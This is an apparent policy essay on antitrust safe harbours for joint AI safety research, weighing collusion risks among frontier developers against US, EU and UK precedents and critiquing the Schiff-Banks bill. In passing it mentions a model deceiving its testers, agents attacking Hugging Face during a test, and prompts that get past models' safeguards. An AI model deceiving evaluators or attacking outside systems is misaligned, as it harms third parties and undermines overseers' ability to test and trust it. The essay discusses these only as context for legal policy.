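Frontier AI has few leading companies, which makes collusion easier. In an industry with six companies, one that does research with a single rival meets 20% of its competitors, more than the danger point that Duso and colleagues estimated. By that measure, almost any joint research between frontier developers would be suspect, but the estimate comes from much larger industries and shouldn't be applied literally to such a small one. Hinloopen's results with three sellers suggest that even a few independent competitors can make collusion harder. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google formed a price cartel, they would lose customers to Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers as prices rose.

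Developers publish many of their prices, usually per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. A company that openly undercut an agreed price would have little time to profit before its rivals responded. Experiments also suggest that tacit collusion is often more common when companies choose prices than when they choose quantities (Suetens and Potters, 2025, *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*). But a developer could cheat on an agreement without changing its published price, because large customers negotiate private discounts and two models with the same list price may use very different numbers of tokens for the same task.

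Fast product change makes a price cartel harder to sustain. The members would have to renegotiate with every new model, and a company that expected to have by far the best model next month would have little reason to accept a fixed share of the market. The threat of losing future cartel profits also does less to deter cheating when nobody knows who will be in the lead next year. But when products change quickly, a rival's release date is more useful to know than its price, and joint tests of unreleased models could easily reveal that date.

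Shared ownership can weaken competition without any agreement. If Microsoft takes from OpenAI a customer worth $100 in profit to either company, it gains $100 but loses about $27 through its 27% stake in OpenAI, which reduces its incentive to compete but doesn't remove it. AI Central reports that Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. Amazon and Alphabet are in a similar position, since both have invested in Anthropic and develop their own models. According to AI Central, Alphabet recorded about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI in the first quarter of 2026.

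The same three companies rent developers the computing power to train and run their models. A cloud supplier can see how much capacity a developer orders, and may be able to guess from that when the developer's next model is coming. In January 2025 the FTC's staff reported that these partnerships could give the cloud companies access to developers' sensitive technical and business information. If two developers use the same supplier, it could pass information between them, and their computing costs may be similar enough to make a common price easier to find. These links exist without a safe harbour, but when a safety project includes both a developer and its investor, the two have less reason to expose each other's misconduct.

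Joint safety research seems unlikely to produce a lasting price cartel among frontier developers. They have outside competitors, their products change too fast, and most safety research doesn't require information about prices. A project that charged royalties on each sale would be more worrying.

Collusion on customers is closer to real safety work. Developers that share signs of distillation may close the same accounts. This is useful if the accounts belong to a laboratory that steals models, but the same information could shut out an honest start-up that was testing several models or training a small one. Even if each developer makes its own decision, a warning from the three largest suppliers could leave the start-up without a supplier.

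The greatest danger is collusion on the level of safety, because research partners can hardly avoid the subject. Suppose three developers jointly study how well experts can find dangerous biological knowledge in a model, and discover that 200 hours of probing reveals 90% of the problems and 400 hours reveals 97%. Sharing this valuable finding is research. But if they then agree that each will do 200 hours, they are colluding, as the German carmakers did over their tanks. Each company saves the cost of another 200 hours and knows that no rival will embarrass it by doing more.

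The AI companies would have motives like those of the carmakers. Customers give them little reward for extra testing, and a developer that showed more testing was possible might lead regulators to require it of everyone. Officials would find it hard to contradict a joint statement that stricter tests were not yet practical, especially if the companies that signed it employed most of the experts. California avoided that problem in 1964 because independent manufacturers had built the devices. Independent AI evaluators could similarly show that stricter tests are practical, provided they can get access to the models.

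The comparison with the carmakers has limits. Some customers, such as hospitals, do pay for safety. AI researchers also publish much more of their work than car engineers do, and employees have publicly criticised their companies' safety decisions. An agreement on 200 hours might therefore leak. The agreement could also improve safety if some developers had previously done only 50. The harm comes from a promise to do no more than the agreed amount, or from an understanding with the same effect.

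Such a promise would be hard to discover. Subscribers notice when prices rise together, but they can't see which tests developers have skipped. People hurt by an inadequately tested model might, like the Californian farmers, have no claim to damages under antitrust law. Informers would also have less to gain in the United States than Daimler had in Europe, because the Justice Department's leniency programme is meant for crimes such as price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing up markets. A developer that confessed to an agreement on testing hours might expose itself to civil suits and get little in return.

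## How earlier safe harbours were limited and supervised

A law that lets rivals work together has to guard against collusion. Legislators and competition authorities have mainly done this either by defining the permitted cooperation and protecting any company that stays within the definition, or by having an official examine each agreement before the protection begins.

The table compares eight schemes. They include the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (called the 1984 Act here), the 2014 statement and the 2015 Act on cybersecurity, and the safety zones of the withdrawn 2000 guidelines. A US law of 2006 lets makers of vaccines and other pandemic countermeasures cooperate, and section 708 of the Defense Production Act does the same for industries that matter to national defence. The EU's block exemption exempts a category of research agreements from the ban in Article 101.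 The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has issued guidance on how companies may cooperate for environmental purposes.

| Scheme | Covers | Leaves out | Disclosure | Prior approval | Remaining liability | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 Act | Joint research, testing, exchange of research data, some joint production, standards bodies | Dividing markets; limits on partners' own sales, production or other research; needless exchange of prices and costs | Names and aims to the Justice Department and FTC; short public notice | None | Rule of reason; actual damages, interest and legal fees | Yes, with no end date |
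| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Exchange of technical data on threats | Prices, costs, output, business plans | None | None | Private and state suits | Yes, until the agencies withdraw it |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Exchange of threat data and defences; help against attacks | Price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts; exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans | None for exchanges between companies | None | No antitrust liability for covered exchanges | Yes, until 11 December |
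| Pandemic countermeasures law | Developing, making, distributing, buying and storing countermeasures | Setting prices; dividing markets or limiting production without express approval | Agreement and reasons to the Attorney General and FTC; transcripts of meetings | Attorney General, in 15 to 25 business days | Full liability for anything outside the approval | Yes, until 31 December |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Whatever the approved agreement covers | Anything outside the approved agreement | Public notices, transcripts and records, with exceptions for secrets | Sponsoring official and Attorney General | Companies must prove their defence | Yes, with no end date; each agreement runs for five years |
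| Safety zones of 2000 | Partners with up to 20% of the market; research with at least three independent rival efforts | Per se illegal agreements | None | None | Private and state suits | No |
| EU block exemption | Joint research and use of its results; competitors with up to 25% of the market | Price-fixing; most limits on output and customers; some limits on partners' own research | None | None | Full liability if an agreement breaks the conditions | Yes, until 30 June 2035 |
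| UK environmental guidance | Agreements with environmental aims | Cartels in disguise | Full account to the CMA if companies want its opinion; public summary | Optional | Private suits | Yes, with no end date |

### Joint research under the 1984 Act

The 1984 Act protects joint ventures, which don't have to be separate companies. The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) defines a joint venture as any group of activities that two or more parties undertake for certain purposes, including experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. Two developers that built a test for dangerous biological knowledge and compared their results would easily fit this definition.

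Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason even if the partners have told nobody about it. To limit damages as well, one partner must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the partners and describes the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes the names and a general description in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rest of the file stays confidential. The partners must also report any change of membership within 90 days.

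Neither agency approves the venture or has to investigate it. The limit on damages applies to any suit filed after the notice takes effect, even if the conduct came earlier, so researchers can start work before the notice appears.

Lower damages could change a cautious lawyer's advice. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $600 million award outweighed a saving of $3 million. If the plaintiffs could recover only their actual loss of $200 million, the expected cost would fall to $2 million before interest and legal fees, and the exchange would be worth the risk. The Act also discourages frivolous suits, because a plaintiff who brings one may have to pay the defendant's costs.

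Congress excluded eight kinds of conduct from the definition of a joint venture. Partners may not divide markets, restrict what each of them sells, or limit production outside the venture, so an agreement to hold back new models would get no protection. They also may not restrict one another's research outside the venture, except where needed to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results.

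A promise to do no more than 200 hours of safety testing would probably break that last rule. If a court decided that testing a product before release wasn't research, the promise might still fall under the final exclusion, which covers unnecessary restrictions on partners' other activities. These exclusions deal quite well with an agreement to do less on safety, though Congress wrote them long before AI was a common concern.

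The exclusions on exchanging information are looser. Partners may share figures on costs, sales and prices if the venture's purpose reasonably requires it. They decide for themselves whether it does, and nobody has to check their judgement unless there is an investigation or a lawsuit.

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that write voluntary technical standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and work by consensus. The limit on damages protects the organisation, but not a company that takes part in an illegal standard from which it is likely to benefit. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning could therefore qualify only if they opened it to others on fair terms, and the three companies could still face treble damages.

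### Warnings about cyberattacks

In their 2014 statement, the agencies saw little danger in companies exchanging technical data on cyber threats, because a rival cannot learn prices or business plans from the signature of a malicious program, and sharing it makes networks safer. The Justice Department had reached a similar view in 2000, when it cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to help power companies exchange warnings.

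Companies don't have to notify anyone before relying on the 2014 statement. Enforcers still refer to it. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward alluded to it in September 2026 when he said he was open to discussing AI safety.

The 2015 Act changed the law itself to protect companies that exchange defensive measures or threat indicators, such as a method of defeating a security control. It also protects companies that help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. Before sharing the data, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Companies don't have to report the exchange to the government.

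Congress added that nothing in the 2015 Act permits price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning. A developer could therefore describe an attack on its unreleased model, but would have no protection for telling a rival when it planned to release the model.

The 2015 Act fits some kinds of AI safety work better than others. An attempt to steal a model from a developer's data centre is clearly a cybersecurity threat. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is harder to classify, because the computer system can remain secure and keep working normally. A company that relied on the Act to share such a prompt would be taking a legal risk.

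### Limits on market share

Another way to limit a safe harbour is to keep the largest companies out. The European Commission's *Block Exemptions* page describes the EU's two exemptions as covering agreements that "can be considered more beneficial than harmful". Companies decide for themselves whether a research agreement meets the conditions, without notifying anyone. If the partners are competitors, their combined market share must not exceed 25%, according to Mondaq's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*.

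The European Commission normally measures market share by the previous calendar year's sales, but uses the three preceding years if that year isn't representative. In a fast-growing market, the choice of period can decide whether partners qualify. Suppose a developer's share rises from 5% to 15% to 31% over three years, while its partner's stays at 6%. Their combined share is 37% on last year's figures but 23% on the three-year average.

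The limit is meant to prevent partners from eliminating competition in a substantial part of the market, as the European Commission (2023) explained when it adopted the current rules. An agreement above the limit isn't automatically illegal, but the partners then have to show that it meets the conditions in Article 101(3). Large frontier developers would often exceed the limit, which would leave them much less certain that their agreements are legal.

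An agreement loses the exemption entirely if it contains certain terms, however small the partners are. The partners may not fix the prices they charge others. They also may not limit output or divide customers, with some exceptions for joint production and sales. And they may not stop one another from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the joint work has ended. Three developers that agreed to limit their testing after a joint project ended would probably lose the exemption under this last rule.

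*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) requires that all partners have access to the final results. If a partner needs another's existing know-how to use those results, it should be able to get that know-how at a fee that doesn't effectively block access. These rules protect a weak partner from a strong one, but give outsiders no right to the results. The regulation also allows the European Commission to withdraw the exemption from an individual agreement.

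Companies did not have to notify the agencies to use the American safety zones, but the agencies could still act in extraordinary circumstances. The zone for research required three rival research efforts by organisations with the assets and the incentive to do closely similar work.

OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps have met that test for a joint project by pointing to Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, if all three were doing comparable work. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have found this harder, because few comparable American developers remain outside it. The test suits safety research better than a limit on sales does, since it depends on whether anyone else could make the same discovery. But all such limits are hard to apply here, because the leading developers are the ones whose cooperation might bring the largest safety benefits and whose collusion would do the most harm.

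### Approval before protection

The law on pandemic countermeasures lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services call a meeting of companies that develop or make vaccines, drugs and similar products. The Secretary chairs it, tells the Justice Department and the FTC about the topics beforehand, and keeps a full transcript. Under the text of the law in PolicyRisk's *Collaboration and coordination*, a company doesn't violate the antitrust laws by attending, but any resulting agreement needs a separate exemption from the Attorney General.

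To request an exemption, the Secretary submits the written agreement and explains its purpose, its methods and why these particular companies need to cooperate. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chairman and must decide within 15 business days, or 25 with an extension. An exemption may cover only conduct that has no substantial anticompetitive effect beyond what is reasonably necessary to make the product available. It takes effect immediately and lasts for three years, after which the Attorney General renews it unless there is reason not to.

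Such an exemption can permit more than the 1984 Act does. For instance, the Attorney General may approve an agreement in which one company makes a vaccine while another makes the drug patients need with it. But no agreement may set the price of a countermeasure. If a company uses the shared information for any purpose the exemption doesn't specify, ordinary antitrust law applies.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can permit even more, but the procedure is longer. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Companies can ask officials to propose a voluntary agreement, but they can't start the process themselves. Under the U.S. Code, it then has four main steps:

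1. The sponsoring department issues rules on how companies may develop and carry out agreements.
2. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings chaired by an official. The department announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, and outsiders may attend unless it has grounds to close the meeting, such as national security.
3. The sponsoring official approves the agreement, certifies that it is necessary and sends it to Congress.
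4. The Attorney General finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the purpose.

A federal employee must attend meetings held to carry out the agreement, and the companies must keep records and let officials inspect them. The participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry, which would make it harder for three leading developers to use such an agreement to exclude everyone else. The government can end the agreement at any time, and anything the participants do afterwards is unprotected. The agreement expires after five years unless it is renewed.

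Section 708 gives companies an affirmative defence. A company has to prove that it acted within the approved agreement and that the government actively supervised it. A plaintiff can overcome the defence by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

Until 1991 a company also had to show that it had acted in good faith. Congress replaced this requirement with the present test, which depends mainly on documents showing what officials approved. Plaintiffs must now prove an improper purpose. The Schiff-Banks bill would make AI companies prove their good faith, as the older rule did.

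Section 708 contains no fixed list of forbidden agreements, so in principle the government could use it to approve coordinated delay. The President would have to find a threat to national defence, and the Attorney General would have to agree that nothing less restrictive would be enough. Such a threat would be easier to establish from a foreign government stealing a model than from a model deceiving its testers.

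The defence also covers discussions to develop an agreement that the President has initiated. This could protect the safety conversations that Amodei wants, without any new law. But officials would have to chair the conversations and, in most cases, announce them in advance.

Recent administrations have used section 708 in other industries. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, President Trump has used it in his second term for nuclear fuel and munitions. The nuclear agreement lets companies coordinate plans for building capacity at every stage, from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel. The munitions order of June 2026 allows agreements under which competitors could share information about supply chains and respond to shortages together.

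### Informal clearance in Britain

The CMA's Green Agreements Guidance, published in October 2023, explains how competitors may cooperate to reduce environmental harm, for example by agreeing to phase out a polluting material. Competitors who are still unsure can describe their plan to the CMA and receive an informal opinion, which is more specific than the guidance but not a formal approval.

If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies change the plan to address any it does raise, the CMA promises not to fine them for that agreement, provided they haven't withheld important information. It publishes a summary of its reasoning so that other companies can follow the same approach without asking. One of its early opinions dealt with a Fairtrade Foundation plan for supermarkets to make longer-term commitments to buy Fairtrade products.

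The CMA's guidance is especially lenient towards agreements that combat climate change. Companies normally have to show that the customers affected by an agreement get a fair share of its benefits. For climate agreements, the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers, because everyone gains from lower emissions. This principle would suit AI safety, where many of the people at risk are not customers of AI companies. But the CMA applies it to climate change agreements, not to safety agreements in general.

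An informal opinion doesn't prevent private suits. These suits are a smaller risk in Britain than in the United States because British courts don't award treble damages, so the same procedure would reassure American companies less.

### Fast protection and careful checks

The main choice is whether protection begins automatically or needs approval. Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt that gets past the safeguards on three companies' models. If the prompt counted as a cyber threat, the 2015 Act would protect a warning sent the same day. The 1984 Act could also protect the warning if the companies had a suitable research agreement, and they could notify the agencies later.

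Under the pandemic law's timetable, the companies would have to wait three to five weeks after submitting their agreement. Section 708 usually takes longer. President Trump delegated his authority under it on 27 March 2020 so that officials could organise medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) later drafted an agreement that would create a committee of government and industry representatives, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreement took effect on 17 August, almost five months after the delegation.

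The nuclear-fuel agreement also took time to prepare. In May 2025 the President ordered the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements, and the department published its procedural rules on 25 August, according to eCFR's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). The President can shorten the procedure after an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure, but that would be too late for a warning meant to prevent the damage.

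Automatic protection is weakly checked because the companies interpret the rules themselves. A notice published under the 1984 Act might list five developers' joint research on tests for dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't include their agreement to stop testing at 200 hours. The Act wouldn't protect that agreement, but this matters only if somebody finds out about it.

An official who had to approve the agreement could ask why it needed a maximum number of hours. The official could also compare it with other agreements involving the same companies, which might reveal that several small projects together included most of the industry. This review can help catch a bad clause in an honest proposal, but companies with a secret cartel are unlikely to submit it for approval.

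From 1962 until 2004, companies that wanted an individual exemption from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements had to notify their agreements to the European Commission. By 1967 the Commission had a backlog of about 37,000 cases, and for decades afterwards it closed most files with an informal letter instead of a formal decision. In a 1999 white paper, it admitted that in some 35 years it had made only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about. The EU then abolished the system and left companies to assess their own agreements, so that the Commission could spend more time looking for cartels.

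Approval doesn't have to take months, though. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. With enough staff and a narrow subject, an agency could probably do the same for AI safety. Seven days would still be too slow for an urgent warning, but acceptable for a year-long joint research programme.

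Officials can also approve a general arrangement once and leave companies free to act within it. Under section 708, for example, the defence covers actions within the scope of an approved plan, so a permanent channel for warnings wouldn't need a new approval for each message. But a federal employee must be at meetings, which is easier to arrange for a monthly committee than for two researchers who need to talk at short notice. And nobody can define the scope in advance to cover every kind of flaw that a future model may have.

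Under these laws, companies can generally do more when officials supervise them more closely. The two laws that require approval can protect agreements to limit products or divide markets, but the 1984 Act and the 2015 Act don't. Lawmakers could therefore accept light supervision more easily in a law that protects only research than in one that also protects coordinated delay.

### Laws that expire

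Congress can also limit an exemption by giving it an end date, so that lawmakers have to reconsider it from time to time. The end date can, however, become a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes. The 2015 cybersecurity Act ran for ten years and lapsed during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. Congress revived it, but it lapsed again early in 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). A temporary spending law has since extended it to 11 December.

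The dispute is over free speech, not antitrust. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that a coalition of 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

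Another lapse could disrupt work on AI. The Treasury Department runs a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, through which companies and government agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities. In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations wrote that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. They were lobbying for an extension, so they had reason to stress the danger, but a programme that relies on voluntary sharing would suffer if company lawyers stopped approving that sharing.

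The pandemic law has had a similar history. Congress has moved its end date seven times since 2023, once by only seven weeks, and the law now expires on 31 December 2026. A company that wants to run a joint laboratory with a rival for several years can't rely on protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

The 1984 Act has no end date. Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but section 708 is one of the few provisions that remain in force regardless (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Section 708 instead limits each agreement to five years, after which officials have to justify it again, and a political dispute over the whole law doesn't end all the agreements.

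### Disuse and suspected abuse

The laws that require approval seem to have attracted few users. Congress had passed the law on countermeasures for emergencies like the COVID-19 pandemic. But when six drug companies wanted to exchange information about factories that could make antibody treatments, they asked the Justice Department for an ordinary business review, an older and weaker form of protection. They evidently found it sufficient, and perhaps more familiar. The department cleared the exchange in July 2020, on the understanding that the companies wouldn't share prices.

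Section 708 has been used more, including for long-standing agreements with shipping companies to carry military cargo in a crisis. But it has rarely been tested. Mondaq's commentary on the Act found no published court decision on the extent of the protection and no report of an Attorney General rejecting an agreement. The commentary suggests that officials settle their objections while drafting the agreements. Alternatively, the Justice Department may find it hard to refuse an agreement that the President has declared important to national defence.

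Section 708 may have been abused during the Suez crisis. In 1956 the US government used it to let American oil companies plan emergency supplies to Europe together. Oil prices rose sharply in January 1957, and the following year a grand jury indicted 29 companies for conspiring to raise them. A judge acquitted the companies in 1960, so the case doesn't prove that the emergency committee helped anyone fix prices, but it shows how hard it is to separate lawful planning from collusion once rivals have been meeting with official approval. The rules on open meetings, transcripts and the Attorney General's written finding were added in 1975.

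The main evidence of possible abuse under the 1984 Act is the study of registered ventures by Duso and his colleagues. A similar study of the 2015 Act would have no list of participants to start from, because companies can exchange warnings without telling anyone. No antitrust scandal has arisen from those exchanges, but abuse would leave little public trace under this law.

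## Designing a harbour that covers safety research and no product-market agreement

The sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill modelled it on the 2015 cybersecurity Act and added several conditions to prevent abuse. A few phrases in its text determine how much collusion it could protect.

### What the bill protects

The bill's information clause protects exchanges of information or assistance about a covered risk. Its delay clause protects agreements to delay or limit AI work in order to reduce such risks.

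The U.S. Senate text is fairly strict about which risks it covers but looser about who may cooperate. It applies to every kind of AI, although the bill's long title mentions frontier models. Any company can use it, including a developer's investors and cloud suppliers. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its biologists or the computing power for a test. The information clause is therefore broad enough for most joint research on the listed risks.

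Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, which means that only an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose. A little good publicity wouldn't disqualify a project, but it is unclear how much commercial benefit would. Suppose two developers spend $10 million on a safeguard, and one of them uses it to win $50 million of business from hospitals. A plaintiff would argue that the sales were a purpose of the project, and the developer would reply that they were only a result. Honest companies can't be sure which argument a court would accept, and a dishonest company could try to hide a commercial purpose by mentioning only safety in its documents.

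A company that receives information must use it for safety and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses, but the sender has no such duty. A developer that warns a careless rival therefore keeps its protection whatever the rival does with the warning. However, the rule also does little to stop a sender from telling rivals more than they need to know.

In court, a company would have to show only that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. The defence would also work against more plaintiffs than agency guidance does, because the bill uses the 2015 Act's definition of the antitrust laws, which includes state laws consistent with federal ones.

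Gail Slater, the former head of the Antitrust Division, called the exemption "well crafted" in Senator Jim Banks's press release. Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely" because of the bill's safeguards. Both judgements are easier to accept for the information clause than for the delay clause.

### Where the ban on price-fixing stops

The bill denies protection to price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts and the exchange of price or cost information. But the opening words of this exclusion limit it to "Subsection (a)(1)", the information clause, so it does not cover the delay clause in subsection (a)(2).

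The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff), doesn't mention this restriction. It lists price-fixing and market allocation only as conduct that stays illegal.

Part of the omission is sensible, because an agreement to keep a model from certain users can look like a boycott or a division of customers, and the full ban might have cancelled much of the delay clause. But no delay requires price fixing, so the drafters could have banned it under both clauses.

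A court would probably refuse to protect a plain price agreement anyway, but market division is a harder case. Suppose one developer agrees to offer its new model only to banks for a year, another agrees to offer its own only to hospitals, and both argue that fewer users mean less misuse. Their agreement limits deployment, so the delay clause covers it. The developers would still have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. But judges often presume that lawmakers who put a ban in one clause and leave it out of the next did so deliberately, so a court might read the delay clause as allowing the agreement.

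The delay clause also covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation". Developers may have good reason to make such an agreement, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But read literally, the clause also covers a promise to do no more than 200 hours of safety testing, which is the kind of collusion that the German carmakers practised. A court could distinguish this from a real precaution only by the purpose of the agreement.

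The bill's ban is also narrower than the one in the 2015 Act, which denies protection to exchanges of customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The bill omits both, presumably because companies fighting distillation need to compare suspicious accounts and companies planning a delay need to discuss dates. A developer could therefore tell a rival when it will release a risky model, and argue that the date relates to a covered risk, without breaking any express ban.

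### Notice, injunctions and the missing end date

Before companies begin a delay, they must notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They need no approval and there is no waiting period, so they could stop work the same day, which suits an emergency. But they don't have to submit the agreement itself, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last.

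The sponsors' summary mentions notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays, so the three largest developers could exchange research for years without any official knowing.

The Justice Department must withhold the notice from the public and may use it only in connection with an injunction. Withholding it keeps attackers from learning about unrepaired flaws, but also keeps customers from learning that an agreement delayed a model, so they are less likely to sue. If a notice revealed a cartel, the department apparently couldn't use it as evidence in a prosecution.

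The Attorney General can seek an injunction against conduct that breaks antitrust law. The companies can block it by proving their defence, unless the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. A pause among American developers might do that by letting a Chinese laboratory overtake them. But the court is not allowed to weigh a gain in safety against the cost to customers. If a two-year delay reduced a covered risk very slightly and cost customers $20 billion, the Attorney General couldn't stop it as long as the developers proved that they acted in good faith and only for safety.

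The bill has no end date, so companies would not face repeated lapses like those of the 2015 Act. But Congress would never have to review the exemption, and if it did, it would find little public evidence of how companies had used it.

### How the text changed

Representative Latta's amendment of June 2026 gave the agencies more control.

| | Latta amendment, 18 June | Schiff-Banks bill, 23 July |
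|---|---|---|
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay | Coordinating or agreeing on a delay |
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction under the exemption | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| What removes protection | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive conduct | The companies fail to prove their defence; for injunctions, also a likely overall increase in covered risks |
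| Where the ban on price-fixing applies | Information clause only | Information clause only |

The amendment to the defence bill that Schiff and Banks submitted on 13 July no longer gave the FTC a right to notice. Its delay clause, as printed in the Congressional Record, still had Latta's wording. Only the bill of 23 July expressly protects agreements to delay.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, either agency could have withdrawn protection from an arrangement that unreasonably harmed competition, even if the companies meant well. Companies would have been less certain of their position, since new officials might take a different view of an old project, but they would also have found two agencies harder to lobby than one.

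No later version of the text was publicly known in early December, although the final defence bill could still contain one.

Congress could get close to a research-only safe harbour by deleting the delay clause. But this would also remove the duty to notify, which applies only to that clause, and the ban would still not mention release dates. A safe harbour for research therefore needs further rules, each of which has a drawback.

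### Defining safety research

A law can define safety research by its purpose, as the bill does, or by a list of activities. The list could include testing models for dangerous behaviour, working out why they misbehave, building safeguards, and exchanging results and warnings. A lawyer can more easily check a research plan against such a list than predict how a court will judge the company's motives.

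Findings that also improve a model's capability are a problem for either definition. If the law excluded them all, researchers might not know until the end of a project whether it had been protected. If it included them all, the leading developers could pool their best training methods and call it safety research. Protection shouldn't depend on the label alone. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue, which the airlines called a joint venture. The courts still ruled against it because it had weakened competition and reduced the number of flights.

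One solution is to judge a project at the start by whether its expected safety results alone would justify its cost. A $6 million project would qualify if the partners expected safety results worth $8 million and better performance worth $5 million, but not if they expected safety results worth $1 million and better performance worth $20 million. Partners that unexpectedly discovered a way to improve capability could each use it, but the safe harbour would not protect a joint product based on it. This test would block the most obvious way to pass off joint product development as safety research, although the partners would write the estimates themselves.

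A research-only safe harbour could cover more kinds of risk than the bill does. The bill is limited to catastrophic risks, which makes sense because it protects agreements to hold back products. Sharing tests that check whether a model gives false medical advice threatens competition much less than those agreements do, so there is little reason to exclude it.

### Forbidden subjects and separate staff

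The safe harbour should not protect discussions or agreements about prices, discounts, customers, output, computing capacity or release dates. This would exclude most of what research partners could use to collude on price. The exclusion would need a few narrow exceptions, because partners have to divide a project's costs and testers have to know how long they will have access to a model. The rule could allow them to discuss the project's own budget and test dates, but not launch dates.

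Customers are the hardest subject to exclude from the safe harbour. According to the summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Warning a rival about those accounts means giving it a list of customers. The law could allow developers to share technical signs, such as network addresses and patterns of prompts, while each decides alone whether to close an account. It should not protect an agreement to refuse the same customers. A start-up flagged by mistake would also need a way to contest the warning.

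Antitrust lawyers often recommend a clean team, a group of employees who may see a rival's information but have no part in setting prices or release dates. This makes it harder for a company to use what it learns about a partner's plans. A clean team is expensive for a start-up with 20 employees, where the same person may test the model and plan its launch. Such a company could send an outside expert instead. Safety researchers on a clean team must still be able to tell their managers that their own company's model is dangerous, so the rule should restrict only what they pass on about other companies' models.

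The agencies used to have a safe harbour for exchanges of business statistics, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wants them to restore it. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, a third party had to manage the collection and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none could supply more than 25% of it, and no individual company's data could be identifiable. ICLE proposes similar conditions for pooling AI training data, and would also require equal access for other companies in the market.

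Such rules would work for figures like average spending on safety tests, although the six-member Frontier Model Forum would have too few contributors if two members declined. But the same rules would make warnings useless, because a developer needs to know about a jailbreak long before three months have passed and can't repair a flaw from an industry average. ICLE would treat technical information on cyber threats separately, and an AI safe harbour could do the same for safety findings.

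The law could also require partners to keep an agenda and minutes for every meeting and to save their messages to each other. A written agenda would make it easier to notice a change of subject like the one in the German carmakers' meetings. These records wouldn't reveal a cartel arranged by telephone. Lawyers worry about minutes because an injured person could use them to show that a company knew about a flaw. To reduce that worry, the law could require minutes to list the subjects discussed, but not the technical findings.

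### Room to do more, and access for outsiders

Partners should not be allowed to promise to limit their own safety research or to do no more than a common standard requires. This rule addresses the most serious danger, collusion on the level of safety, and hardly burdens honest companies because their projects don't need a cap on safety work. The only exception they need is for promises to keep a partner's data confidential.

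Outsiders should be able to use the finished tests and safeguards on fair terms, so that the leading developers can't use a private test to keep out new competitors. But if outsiders can use the results for free, a developer may wait for others to pay for the research.

An entry fee would reduce this problem. Suppose three developers spend $4 million each on a test. If a fourth later pays them $3 million, which they divide equally, each of the four will have paid $3 million. That would be 15% of revenue for a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million, so small companies should pay less. The fee should also be a fixed sum, since a charge on every sale would push up prices.

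Some tests contain prompts that would help an attacker. An independent body could run these tests on an outsider's model and report the results without revealing the prompts. The outsider would have to trust that body with its model and might have to wait its turn.

### Public notice, outside checks and an end date

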